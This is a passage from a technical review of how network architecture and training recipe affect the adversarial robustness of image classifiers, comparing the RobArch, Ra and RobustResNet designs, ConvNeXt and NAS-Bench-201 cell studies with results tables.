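*Robust Principles* replaces the fixed numbers with a ratio. For a network with $n$ stages, let $D_i$ be the number of blocks in stage $i$ and $W_i$ the number of channels in its 3×3 convolutions. The width-depth ratio is

$$\frac{W_1/D_1 + W_2/D_2 + \dots + W_{n-1}/D_{n-1}}{n-1}.$$

The sum leaves out the last stage because a smaller last stage already helps. Peng and colleagues took the most accurate 10% of their randomly sampled networks at each attack budget and found that ratios between 7.5 and 13.5 were common to all the budgets. ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32, so the rule favours networks that are deeper and narrower than ResNet-50.

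However, the published widths do not fit this definition. Peng and colleagues list 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels for Ra ResNet-50 and a ratio of 8.99, but a network with those widths would have only about 9 million parameters. If the listed widths are the channels in each of two groups, the true widths are twice as large and the network has the expected 26.15 million parameters. With all channels counted, the ratio is about 18, which is outside the recommended range but well below 32. The recommended range may also be based on channels per group, in which case it corresponds to ratios between 15 and 27 with all channels counted.

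An experiment in *RobArch* shows how accuracy changes along this scale. The seven networks in the table each have 25.2 to 25.7 million parameters and two convolution groups. The ratios are calculated from their listed sizes, with all channels counted.

| Blocks per stage | Width-depth ratio | Clean | PGD 4/255 | PGD 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 1 | 148 | 54.28% | 29.10% | 11.83% |
| 2, 4, 7, 1 | 65 | 57.25% | 31.52% | 13.59% |
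| 4, 6, 10, 1 | 34 | 57.08% | 32.32% | 14.46% |
| 5, 8, 13, 1 | 24 | 57.24% | 33.05% | 15.36% |
| 8, 12, 20, 2 | 13 | 57.74% | 33.15% | 14.87% |
| 10, 16, 26, 2 | 9 | 61.36% | 27.23% | 5.67% |
| 20, 32, 52, 4 | 3 | 55.76% | 31.31% | 13.03% |

PGD accuracy rises as the networks become deeper and narrower, then levels off at ratios between 24 and 13. The next network, with a ratio of 9, overfitted catastrophically. Peng and colleagues chose the arrangement 5, 8, 13, 1 partly to avoid this. The best depth under Fast-AT may therefore depend on both the architecture and the point at which single-step training becomes unstable.

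For small images, Huang and colleagues studied depth and width separately before combining them. Across their 343 depth settings and 512 width settings, adding blocks or channels did not reliably raise robustness, and networks with similar compute differed widely. The best ones tended to divide their blocks among the three stages in the ratio 2:2:1 and their widening factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1. Next, they varied the balance between total depth and total width at fixed compute. Robustness peaked when

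$$\frac{\sum D_i}{\sum D_i + \sum W_i} \approx 0.7,$$

where $W_i$ is now the widening factor, and fell quickly beyond that point. This is their 7:3 rule, which they call RobustScaling. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that sum to 30, so its value is 0.29. The rule cannot be applied directly to ResNet-50, because a widening factor of 1 stands for 16, 32 or 64 channels depending on the stage of a wide residual network.

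The two rules use different units but lead to similar networks. WRN-A1, the smallest network that Huang and colleagues built from basic blocks with the 7:3 rule, has a width-depth ratio of about 11, compared with 60 for WRN-28-10. This is within the range in *Robust Principles*. WRN-A1 was also more robust than WRN-70-16, though it has one fourteenth of the parameters and uses one eighth of the compute.

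### RobArch and the Ra networks on ImageNet

RobArch has three sizes, and *Robust Principles* gives three Ra networks for ImageNet. The table pairs them and lists their scores after standard adversarial training. The channel counts in the first two rows are calculated from the Ra widths, treating those widths as two groups.

| Networks | Blocks per stage | Output channels per stage | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack of the standard network |
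|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-S, Ra ResNet-50 | 5, 8, 13, 1 | 288, 576, 1,120, 2,160 | 26M | 70.17% | 44.14% | 34.96% (ResNet-50) |
| RobArch-M, Ra ResNet-101 | 7, 11, 18, 1 | 336, 672, 1,328, 2,624 | 46M | 71.88% | 46.26% | 39.78% (ResNet-101) |
| RobArch-L, Ra WRN-101-2 | 7, 11, 18, 1 | 512, 1,024, 2,016, 4,032 | 104M | 73.44% | 48.94% | 42.00% (WRN-101-2, 127M) |

The paired networks have identical scores, including their accuracy under 100-step PGD at three budgets. Separate training runs would differ by a few tenths of a point, so the two papers almost certainly report the same trained networks. They therefore count as one body of evidence here, and the later paper is not a replication.

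One remaining difference between the specifications is that RobArch-S lacks the first batch normalisation layer in each block, while *Robust Principles* does not mention removing it. The shared AutoAttack figures most likely belong to the version without the layer. This hardly affects the results, because the two versions scored almost the same under Fast-AT: 39.88% without the layer and an average of 39.65% for the Ra version.

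Ra ResNet-50's gain of 9.18 points over ResNet-50 is too large to come from extra compute. Based on its layer sizes, it needs about 6.2 billion multiply-adds per image, about 50% more than ResNet-50. ResNet-101 needs 7.9 billion and has 19 million more parameters, yet its AutoAttack accuracy is 4.36 points lower than Ra ResNet-50's.

Peng and colleagues made RobArch-M by multiplying the number of blocks in RobArch-S by about 1.4, and they concluded that adding depth was the most effective way to enlarge the network. But depth alone would bring RobArch-S to only about 33 million parameters, and RobArch-M has 46 million. RobArch-M is also 17% to 21% wider, according to the calculated channel counts. Its lead of 0.63 points over a candidate that was only widened therefore reflects both depth and width.

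Further depth stopped helping at the largest size. RobArch-L is as deep as RobArch-M but wider, and it reached 43.81% PGD accuracy under Fast-AT. Deeper and narrower versions with the same 104 million parameters reached 43.09% and 42.85%.

In January 2023, Peng and colleagues reported that RobArch had the highest AutoAttack accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard for ImageNet. The previous leaders were XCiT networks, vision transformers that another team had trained with its own recipe. RobArch led by 2.36, 1.02 and 1.34 points at three matching sizes, but the last two margins are close to the noise on 5,000 test images. XCiT had higher clean accuracy at all three sizes.

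### RobustResNet-A1 to A4

Huang and colleagues built the RobustResNets by applying the 7:3 rule to RobustResBlock, their bottleneck block with hierarchical convolutions and residual SE. Compute roughly doubles from one network to the next, and the number of blocks grows from 35 in A1 to 68 in A4. The table compares each RobustResNet with a wide residual network of similar compute, both trained with TRADES. Arrows run from the wide residual network to the RobustResNet.

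| Networks | Parameters | Compute (billion multiply-adds) | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 → A1 | 36.5M → 19.2M | 5.2 → 5.1 | 84.62 → 85.46% | 51.66 → 54.42% | 25.26 → 26.75% |
| WRN-34-12 → A2 | 66.5M → 39.0M | 9.6 → 10.8 | 84.93 → 85.80% | 51.97 → 55.49% | 25.47 → 27.68% |
| WRN-46-14 → A3 | 128M → 75.9M | 18.6 → 19.9 | 85.22 → 86.79% | 52.63 → 55.84% | 26.28 → 28.48% |
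| WRN-70-16 → A4 | 267M → 147M | 38.8 → 39.4 | 85.51 → 87.10% | 52.80 → 56.29% | 26.12 → 29.00% |

These gains of about three points on CIFAR-10 come with little or no extra compute and far fewer parameters, so network size cannot explain them. Architecture also matters more than size among the networks in the table. A1 is 1.62 points more robust than WRN-70-16, while A4 uses eight times as much compute as A1 but is only 1.87 points more robust than A1.

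The gains from the block and the scaling rule also overlap. According to Huang and colleagues, the new block alone raises AutoAttack accuracy by about 3 points and the scaling rule alone by about 2.5, but the two together raise it by only about 3.5. One of their largest networks combines RobustResBlock with the uniform depth and width of WRN-70-16. It has 270 million parameters and reached 60.48% PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10. A4 uses the same block and compute but follows the 7:3 scaling rule, and it reached 60.26%. The rule reduced the parameter count by 123 million without measurably improving robustness. Its 0.37-point gain on CIFAR-100 is also within the noise.

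The best results at publication came from longer training with data augmentation and weight averaging. A4 reached 61.10% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data, compared with 60.07% for another team's WRN-70-16. With 500,000 additional images, A1 reached 63.70% and ranked seventh on RobustBench in December 2022. The six models ranked above it each had at least 250 million more parameters.

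### The Ra networks on small images

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Peng and colleagues made Ra versions of ResNet-50 and four wide residual networks. The Ra versions of the wide networks have many more blocks in the first two stages and fewer channels than the originals, and they use plain SE and SiLU. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, with arrows from each standard network's accuracy to that of its Ra version.

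| Network | Blocks per stage, Ra version | Parameters | Standard adversarial training | With 1 million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-22-10 | 13, 15, 2 | 27M | 48.38 → 51.30% | Not reported |
| WRN-28-10 | 14, 16, 3 | 37M | 48.45 → 51.96% | 61.66 → 65.11% |
| WRN-34-12 | 18, 20, 5 | 67M | 49.35 → 51.78% | 62.83 → 65.71% |
| WRN-70-16 | 30, 31, 10 | 267M | 50.19 → 52.13% | 65.02 → 66.33% |

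On CIFAR-10, Ra ResNet-50 gained 0.97 points with standard adversarial training, much less than on ImageNet, and the whole family's gains vary with the recipe. A Ra WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images has the highest score in the paper, 71.07%. Peng and colleagues advertised it on their conference poster as first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The standard WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% with the same data, and a difference of 0.38 points on 10,000 images is within the noise.

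These pairs match in parameters but not in compute, because moving blocks to the early stages applies more weights on large grids. If Ra WRN-28-10 keeps the full 32×32 grid in its first stage, as wide residual networks do, it needs about 9.7 billion multiply-adds, compared with 5.2 billion for WRN-28-10. WRN-34-12 is closer in compute, at 9.6 billion. Ra WRN-28-10 keeps most of its gain when compared with that network instead. The gain falls from 3.51 to 2.61 points under standard adversarial training, and from 3.45 to 2.28 with the generated images.

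Neither team tested the other's networks, but their AutoAttack scores for WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 nearly agree, so their results can be roughly compared. With TRADES, RobustResNet-A1 reached 54.42% and Ra WRN-28-10 reached 52.10%, although A1 has about half the parameters and uses about half the compute. A1 also gained more PGD accuracy under standard adversarial training, 5.18 points against 3.09. The RobustResNet design therefore looks stronger on small images, but only the RobArch and Ra design has results on full-size photographs.

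## How the training recipe changes the verdict on a component

Training every design with the same recipe makes a comparison controlled, but it can still be unfair because the recipe may work for one design and fail for another. The resulting performance gap then looks as if it comes from the designs themselves.

In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) reversed the ranking of a small XCiT vision transformer and a ResNet-50 with GELU activations by changing the transformer's training recipe. They first adversarially trained the XCiT on ImageNet with its designers' recipe for ordinary training, which uses heavy data augmentation that blends pairs of images, distorts them at random and blanks out parts of them. The XCiT reached 28.70% AutoAttack accuracy, 6.81 points below the ResNet-50. Debenedetti and colleagues then dropped the heavy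 augmentation, raised the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training, and increased the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. With these changes, the XCiT reached 41.78%, 6.27 points above the ResNet-50.

The new recipe came from training 32 smaller models on 100 ImageNet classes. Removing all four heavy augmentations raised robust accuracy by 3.84 points, and the most robust models also had the best clean accuracy. The same augmentations help transformers in ordinary training.

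Let $a(c,r)$ be the robust accuracy of a network with design $c$ after training with recipe $r$. A study with one fixed recipe $r_0$ measures

$$a(c_1,r_0)-a(c_0,r_0).$$

If each design may use the best recipe from a set $R$, the comparison becomes

$$\max_{r\in R} a(c_1,r)-\max_{r\in R} a(c_0,r).$$

The first difference is useful to someone who will train with $r_0$. The second is closer to what people usually mean by a robust design. The two have opposite signs in the XCiT example.

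### Small stem kernels under single-step training

In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues changed the size of ResNet-50's stem kernel and trained each version with Fast-AT.

| Stem kernel | Clean | PGD 2/255 | PGD 4/255 | PGD 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 38.93% | 0.46% | 0.55% | 0.30% |
| 5×5 | 59.59% | 0.38% | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| 7×7 (ResNet-50) | 56.09% | 42.66% | 30.43% | 12.61% |
| 9×9 | 55.75% | 43.00% | 31.19% | 13.63% |

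Peng and colleagues attribute both failures to overfitting to the single-step attack. The 5×5 version has the usual signs of catastrophic overfitting, with clean accuracy 3.50 points above ResNet-50's and almost no resistance to PGD. The 3×3 version also lost 17 points of clean accuracy, so a collapse can reduce clean accuracy too.

These scores can't be used to estimate how robust either network would be after multi-step training. Other networks with 3×3 stem kernels do well under such training, including wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and the ConvNeXt that Singh and colleagues gave a convolutional stem and trained with two attack steps per image. But both differ from ResNet-50 in many other ways, so their results don't show whether a 3×3 kernel would raise or lower ResNet-50's score.

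Fast-AT training collapsed with both smaller stem kernels but ran normally with both larger ones, which suggests that a small stem kernel makes single-step training less stable. This evidence is tentative because there was only one run per size, and a small change in the attack's step size can also trigger a collapse.

Checking the results with a second attack step would have increased training compute by only about half, from two forward and backward passes per image to three. Researchers have also proposed several remedies for catastrophic overfitting that keep single-step training, but Peng and colleagues note that few people had tested them on the full ImageNet.

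In the same study, ShuffleNet V2, a small network for mobile devices, also collapsed this way, with 49.99% clean accuracy and 0.01% PGD accuracy. SqueezeNet 1.1 scored low for a different reason. Its accuracy was 0.10% on every test, including clean images, which is what random guessing would give with 1,000 classes, so the network learned nothing.

### ConvNeXt under different recipes

ConvNeXt-T reached only 10.51% PGD accuracy at 4/255 after Fast-AT, apparently because it learned little in 15 passes over the data with an optimiser and learning rate chosen for ResNets. Catastrophic overfitting doesn't appear to be the cause, since clean accuracy was also very low, at 21.35%, and about half of the images the network classified correctly were still classified correctly under attack, compared with 54% for ResNet-50. Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, had a similar result, with 38.83% clean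 and 18.49% PGD accuracy.

In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues also list another team's ConvNeXt-T, with 67.60% clean and 41.60% AutoAttack accuracy. The source of these scores is uncertain. Debenedetti and colleagues applied their light recipe to ConvNeXt, but Singh and colleagues list that network at 71.60% clean and 44.40% AutoAttack accuracy. One of Singh and colleagues' own ConvNeXt-T networks has 41.6% AutoAttack accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 69.4%. The scores in *Robust Principles* may come from an earlier version of one of these papers. All three AutoAttack scores are far above the Fast-AT result.

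Singh and colleagues built their recipe in steps and trained several architectures at each one. Each row of the table adds one change to the recipe in the row above. The columns after the first two give AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255.

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 64.0% | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 31.8% |
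| Start from a clean-trained network | 69.4% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 38.9% | 39.1% |
| Heavy augmentation | 71.0% | 46.5% | 47.5% | 38.5% | 39.2% |
| 300 epochs | 72.4% | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.2% | 44.0% |

The recipe added 11.5 points to ConvNeXt-T, while the new stem added at most one point at any stage. The number of attack steps had a smaller effect. Using one attack step instead of two lowered the convolutional-stem version from 47.5% to 46.4% after 50 epochs, and using three raised it from 49.5% to 50.2% after 300.

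The benefit of heavy augmentation depended on the architecture and the rest of the recipe. It improved ConvNeXt-T by 4.9 points, but changed the isotropic ConvNeXt and the ViT by less than half a point until they were trained for longer. It also required starting from clean-trained weights, because training ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights failed. This may explain why Debenedetti and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about augmentation.

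The stem's effect was more stable. The convolutional stem was better at every step of the recipe, by 0.5 to 1.0 points in ConvNeXt-T and by 2.6 to 5.2 in ViT-S.

### ConvNeXt as a counterexample

ConvNeXt combines four features that did badly, or no better than the alternatives, in the ResNet-50 ablations. The table gives each feature's effect on PGD accuracy in ResNet-50 after Fast-AT and how the feature differs in ConvNeXt.

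| Feature | Effect in ResNet-50 | Difference in ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Patchify stem | 1.09 points above the original stem, 1.40 below postponed downsampling | Same 4×4 patches, but with different blocks after them |
| Inverted bottleneck, middle four times as wide as the output | −5.13 points | Depthwise middle layer, so block outputs can stay wide |
| Depthwise convolution | +0.02 points, but 1.64 below two groups | 7×7 kernels instead of 3×3 |
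| One activation per block | −2.28 to −8.19 points | A smooth activation on the wide middle layer |

Under suitable recipes, ConvNeXt-T is much more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50, so these features do not always lower robustness. Singh and colleagues list a GELU ResNet-50 at 35.54% after 100 epochs and the ConvNeXt-T from Debenedetti and colleagues at 44.40% after 110. Both were trained with one attack step per image, and they are fairly close in size. The ResNet-50 has 25.0 million parameters and uses 4.1 billion multiply-adds, while the ConvNeXt-T has 28.6 million and uses 4.5 billion. The gap of 8.86 points is too large for differences in size or training length to explain.

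Debenedetti and colleagues searched for settings that suited modern architectures, but the ResNet-50 was trained with a conventional ResNet recipe, so some of the gap may come from better tuning. A ResNet-50 trained with the full recipe of Singh and colleagues would be a better comparison, but their study doesn't include one.

ConvNeXt's success refutes two general rules in *RobArch*, that inverted bottlenecks harm robustness and that reducing the number of activations severely hurts it. It doesn't contradict the measurements behind those rules, which concern changes to ResNet-50 under Fast-AT. The inverted bottleneck in that experiment left only 200 output channels in the last stage, while ConvNeXt-T has 768. The activation experiment also deleted ReLUs from an existing ResNet block, whereas ConvNeXt's block was designed around one activation.

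ConvNeXt's success does not show that any of the four features helps, because the network's large kernels, different normalisation layer and smooth activations could compensate for any harm the features cause. The patchify stem appears to be slightly harmful even in ConvNeXt, since replacing it gave a small gain at every step of the recipe. Testing the other features would require similar swaps, such as adding activations to ConvNeXt's blocks and training both versions with a recipe that suits them.

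Researchers still compare robust networks trained with different recipes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* uses a ResNet-101 and a ConvNeXt-L, both trained with three attack steps. The ResNet-101 was trained with SGD on a shorter schedule, while the ConvNeXt-L was trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation. On 1,000 images, AutoAttack accuracy is 42.2% for the ResNet-101 and 60.1% for the ConvNeXt-L. The ConvNeXt-L also has more than four times as many parameters, so the 17.9-point gap combines the effects of architecture, size and recipe.

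### Smooth activations and weight decay

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation was one of the most effective changes to ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, SiLU raised PGD accuracy by 3.48 points and GELU by 2.53. On small images, Huang and colleagues found that the benefit depended heavily on the training settings and the dataset, and they kept ReLU in RobustResBlock.

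Besides their usual 100-epoch recipe, Huang and colleagues used an advanced one that runs TRADES for 400 epochs with larger batches and averages the network's weights during training. Among the settings they examined, they found that smooth activations worked well only when weight decay excluded the learned parameters of batch normalisation.

Batch normalisation first standardises a feature to $\hat{x}$ and then outputs

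$$y = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Weight decay pulls both towards zero. The algebra suggests why this could matter more for smooth activations than for ReLU. For any positive factor $s$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(sy) = s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y),$$

so shrinking the input of a ReLU only rescales its output, and the next layer can undo that. SiLU has no such property. It turns inputs of 1 and −1 into 0.731 and −0.269, a strong asymmetry. But it turns 0.1 and −0.1 into 0.0525 and −0.0475, almost the same as halving each input. If weight decay makes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ small, SiLU therefore becomes nearly linear and the network loses some of its ability to represent complex functions. This is a possible explanation, and confirming it would require measuring $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in networks trained both ways.

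Peng and colleagues replied that excluding these parameters from weight decay is the correct implementation, citing earlier research on normalisation and common programming practice. They also said that Huang and colleagues' result contradicted a consensus that smooth activations help.

Both teams found that smooth activations can help when weight decay excludes the batch normalisation parameters. They disagree about whether applying weight decay to those parameters too is a legitimate recipe or a mistake. Common practice supports Peng and colleagues on that point, but earlier comparisons that applied weight decay to every parameter may have underestimated the benefit of smooth activations.

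The reply doesn't fully answer the claim that the benefit varies between datasets. Peng and colleagues say that smooth activations consistently improve robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but their CIFAR results come from networks in which SiLU is one of several changes. They isolated SiLU's effect only on ImageNet, under Fast-AT.

Findings on activations with learned parameters conflict in a similar way. Earlier work on CIFAR-10 found that two parametric versions of SiLU were more robust than plain SiLU in WRN-28-10 but less robust in ResNet-18. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues found that the same two versions gained 3.17 and 1.63 points over ReLU, less than plain SiLU did. The 0.31-point difference between SiLU and the better of the two is too small to rank them from single runs.

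### Family gains under different recipes

The gain from a complete robust architecture also depends on the recipe. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues trained ordinary networks and their Ra versions with up to four recipes per network. The table shows the gain in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. The last two columns cover training with images from a generative model.

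| Network | Standard | TRADES | MART | 1 million generated images | 50 million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.97 | 1.32 | 2.02 | Not reported | Not reported |
| WRN-22-10 | 2.92 | 0.65 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 3.45 | Not reported |
| WRN-34-12 | 2.43 | Not reported | Not reported | 2.88 | Not reported |
| WRN-70-16 | 1.94 | Not reported | Not reported | 1.31 | 0.38 |

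The Ra design improved WRN-28-10 by 3.51 points under standard adversarial training but by only 0.31 under TRADES. The gain shrank because TRADES raised the ordinary network from 48.45% to 51.79%, but the Ra version only from 51.96% to 52.10%. Either change alone adds more than three points, and combining them adds little more.

This interaction is the difference between two differences:

$$I = \big[a(c_1,r_1)-a(c_0,r_1)\big]-\big[a(c_1,r_2)-a(c_0,r_2)\big].$$

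The interaction here is 3.20 points. If each gain from single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, as estimated earlier for CIFAR-10, the interaction has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain an interaction this large.

The pattern doesn't hold for every network. ResNet-50 gained slightly more under TRADES than under standard training, and still more under MART. On CIFAR-100, the gain for WRN-28-10 fell from 1.50 to 0.21 points under TRADES, but the gain for WRN-22-10 rose from 0.81 to 1.41. There is no simple rule for predicting a Ra design's gain from the loss.

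A component's gain does not necessarily shrink when the baseline is higher. With a million generated images, the ordinary WRN-28-10 reached 61.66%, about ten points above its TRADES score, and the Ra version scored 3.45 points higher than that.

For the largest network, the gain shrank from 1.94 points to 1.31 and then 0.38 as the amount of data grew. This is thin evidence that enough data makes architecture unimportant, because each drop is about the size of the noise. Under 20-step PGD, the gains were 2.75, 1.27 and 1.39 points, so increasing the generated data from 1 million to 50 million images did not reduce the gain on that test.

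The choice of attack matters most when the recipes use different losses. The ordinary WRN-28-10 scored higher after MART than after TRADES under PGD (57.00% against 55.69%), but lower under AutoAttack (50.30% against 51.79%). Using only PGD would therefore have favored MART. For ResNet-50 trained with MART, the measured benefit of the Ra design was also larger under PGD (3.77 points) than under AutoAttack (2.02 points).

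On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues found large gains with both recipes they tried. At 4/255, the Ra version of ResNet-50 gained 9.06 points under ten-step PGD after Fast-AT, and 8.81 under 100-step PGD after standard adversarial training. The gap between recipes was wider for the larger networks. ResNet-101 gained 8.16 points with Fast-AT and 6.13 with standard adversarial training, and WRN-101-2 gained 7.58 and 5.76. Fast-AT may therefore exaggerate the benefit for larger networks by about two points, although the Ra version did better with both recipes in every case.

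### Architecture, pre-training and loss in fine-tuning

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* studies these interactions on a larger scale. It uses robust fine-tuning to adapt 40 pretrained networks, covering 19 architectures with 5 to 90 million parameters, to six image datasets. Robust fine-tuning means adversarially training an already trained network on a new and usually smaller dataset.

The researchers adapted each of the 40 networks to each of six datasets, using two losses, standard adversarial training and TRADES. With each loss, they trained all the weights for 50 epochs, all the weights for 5 epochs, or only a new final layer for 50 epochs. Each attack during training had ten steps and a budget of 4/255. The researchers tested the resulting 1,440 configurations on clean images, under AutoAttack with three norms, and on images with common corruptions such as blur and noise.

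The study optimised hyperparameters for each configuration, unlike earlier benchmarks that applied one set to everything. When training the whole network, the researchers allowed separate learning rates and weight decay for the pretrained layers and the new classifier. An architecture is therefore less likely to rank low only because a shared setting suits it badly.

Several of the findings are interactions:

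- TRADES did better than standard adversarial training overall, and its advantage was significant in large models.
- Networks pretrained on ordinary supervised classification generalised best with enough compute, but adversarially pretrained networks won when fine-tuning was short or limited to the last layer.
- The benefit of adversarial pretraining shrank in larger architectures.
- Adversarially pretrained networks could improve further when fine-tuning used a different loss from pretraining.

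Convolutional networks did better overall than attention-based networks. The ranking among convolutional networks could still change with the loss function, as it did for the adversarially pretrained ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50.

These results apply to small datasets and pretrained networks, so they may not carry over to training on ImageNet from random weights. The study compares whole architectures, so it can show that the ranking of ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 depends on the loss, but not whether the stem, the kernels or the block shape is responsible. Only five of the 40 networks had adversarial pretraining, which makes conclusions about that group less certain.

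### Tuning the recipe for each architecture

In a fairer component study, researchers would tune the training recipe for each design using the same number of trial runs and the same compute per run, and would choose the winning settings on images outside the test set. If one design had more trials, picking the best run would favour it.

The search should include the settings that, on the evidence here, are most likely to interact with architecture: the optimiser and learning rate, the strength of augmentation, the starting weights, the loss, and whether weight decay applies to batch normalisation parameters. Other settings may need less attention. Singh and colleagues varied weight decay and label smoothing around their default values and saw no effect on robustness, although a larger weight decay was part of the recipe that worked for XCiT.

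A full search would take a lot of computing time. Training one ResNet-50 with Fast-AT takes about 12 hours on a four-card machine, so training 150 networks of that size would take about 75 days. Trying nine recipes for each would take nearly two years, and multi-step training would take much longer.

Smaller experiments can reduce the compute needed to search for a training recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues searched with a small model and 100 classes, then confirmed the result on the full dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also reports that a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning can help identify good configurations. Either shortcut needs a final check at full scale, since the best recipe may be different for a small model.

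A much smaller design would already help for a single component. Researchers could train networks with and without it under a conventional and a modern recipe, using three random seeds for each combination. These twelve runs would show whether the component helps under both recipes and how much its effect differs between them. If a run collapsed, they could repeat it with more attack steps before recording a score for the component.

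## Evidence from large collections of trained networks

Researchers can also gather many trained networks and look for parts that the robust ones share. This covers far more designs than changing one part at a time, but it isolates the effect of each part less well, because two networks in a collection usually differ in several ways, as RegNetX and RegNetY do. Of the three large collections that bear on block-level parts, only one consists entirely of adversarially trained networks. Its most robust designs use 3×3 convolutions in most positions, plus a skip connection from the start of the block to the end.

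### A complete set of small blocks

A collection of networks isolates the effects of individual design choices better if it contains every design that a fixed set of choices allows, because researchers can then compare each network with others that differ from it in exactly one choice. NAS-Bench-201, a standard set of designs for research on automated network design, is complete in this way. Its networks share one overall layout and differ only in the cell, a small block that each network repeats many times.

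A cell has an input, two intermediate feature maps and an output. An edge connects each of these four points to every later one, for a total of six edges. Each edge has one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or nothing. This gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, of which 6,466 are distinct once equivalent ones are merged.

Two studies tested all 6,466 designs. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) attacked existing networks that had been trained without adversarial training. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained every design adversarially, using seven PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 120-class version of ImageNet with 16×16 images. Each run was repeated with three seeds, and the whole project took about 107,000 GPU-hours.

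### Normal training gives a different ranking

Wu and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 rankings with those from the normally trained networks. In the table, a correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. All attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Measure | Rank correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
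| Clean accuracy after normal training | 0.970 |
| Accuracy under a single-step attack after normal training | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy after normal training | 0.382 |

PGD accuracy after normal training poorly predicts PGD accuracy after adversarial training, probably because multi-step attacks at 8/255 defeat nearly every normally trained network, so the order of the remaining scores means little. Even at 1/255, the networks that Jung and colleagues selected for high clean accuracy kept only about 18% accuracy under one of AutoAttack's PGD variants. Their rankings under multi-step attacks were also almost uncorrelated or negatively correlated across datasets, whereas rankings after adversarial training agreed closely across the three datasets.

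The high correlations are for the whole set, which includes very weak cells. Wu and colleagues found that the clean and robust rankings differed more among the best designs, so clean accuracy alone can't identify the most robust cell.

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) argue in *NERO-Net* that adversarial training conceals how much robustness comes from the architecture, so they searched for convolutional networks that resist a single-step attack after normal training. Their best network reached 93% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47% under that attack. After adversarial training, it reached about 40% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 48.45% for the ordinary WRN-28-10 that Peng and colleagues trained. The two networks differ in more than their architecture, but the comparison gives no evidence that robustness after normal training is an advantage in adversarial training.

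### Operations that go with robustness

The ten most robust cells after adversarial training resemble one another. Wu and colleagues found 3×3 convolutions on most edges, but a skip connection did best on the edge directly from the cell's input to its output.

The preference for 3×3 convolutions may partly reflect size, since they have more weights than any other available operation. Size can't explain the skip connection, because a 3×3 convolution on that edge would have given the network more parameters. This is some of the best available evidence that skip connections improve robustness, although it doesn't come from comparing the same cells with and without one.

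A result from Wu and colleagues also supports this. They grouped the cells by the number of edges with no operation and reported the most robust design in each group. The last column of the table is calculated from their CIFAR-10 scores.

| Operations in the cell | Clean | PGD 3/255 | PGD 8/255 | PGD 8/255 as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 79.46% | 69.24% | 48.26% | 60.7% |
| 5 | 79.28% | 68.74% | 47.98% | 60.5% |
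| 4 | 78.42% | 67.79% | 47.11% | 60.1% |
| 3 | 74.56% | 64.72% | 44.42% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 53.20% | 45.28% | 31.91% | 60.0% |

Going from six operations to three lowered PGD accuracy at 8/255 by 3.84 points, but going from three to two lowered it by another 12.51. A cell with two operations can only be a single path, so it can't include a skip connection around a convolution. A cell with three can hold two convolutions in a row and a skip connection around them, which is the layout of a basic residual block. The table doesn't identify the winning cells, so the lost operation could have been a skip connection or a third convolution.

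Jung and colleagues compared networks of equal size by selecting the 408 cells with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, which all have the same number of parameters. These networks also need nearly the same compute, because cells don't change the grid size. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over several attacks and perturbation sizes, ranged from 21% to 40%.

In most of the top 20 cells in this group, the two convolutions come one after the other. None of the 20 has a convolution running directly from input to output, and Jung and colleagues suggest that a single convolution there makes the network more sensitive to attack. A skip connection there did no apparent harm.

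The 19-point spread comes from normally trained networks and includes attack budgets as small as 0.1/255, so it may not apply to adversarially trained networks. The scores that Wu and colleagues released for all 6,466 designs allow the same calculation.

One finding from normal training seems not to carry over to adversarial training. Starting from the cell with the highest clean accuracy, Jung and colleagues replaced a 3×3 convolution between the two intermediate feature maps with average pooling. The network lost some clean accuracy but became more robust, despite having fewer parameters. In the adversarially trained set, however, most of the top cells have a 3×3 convolution in that position.

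### RobustART and full-size photographs

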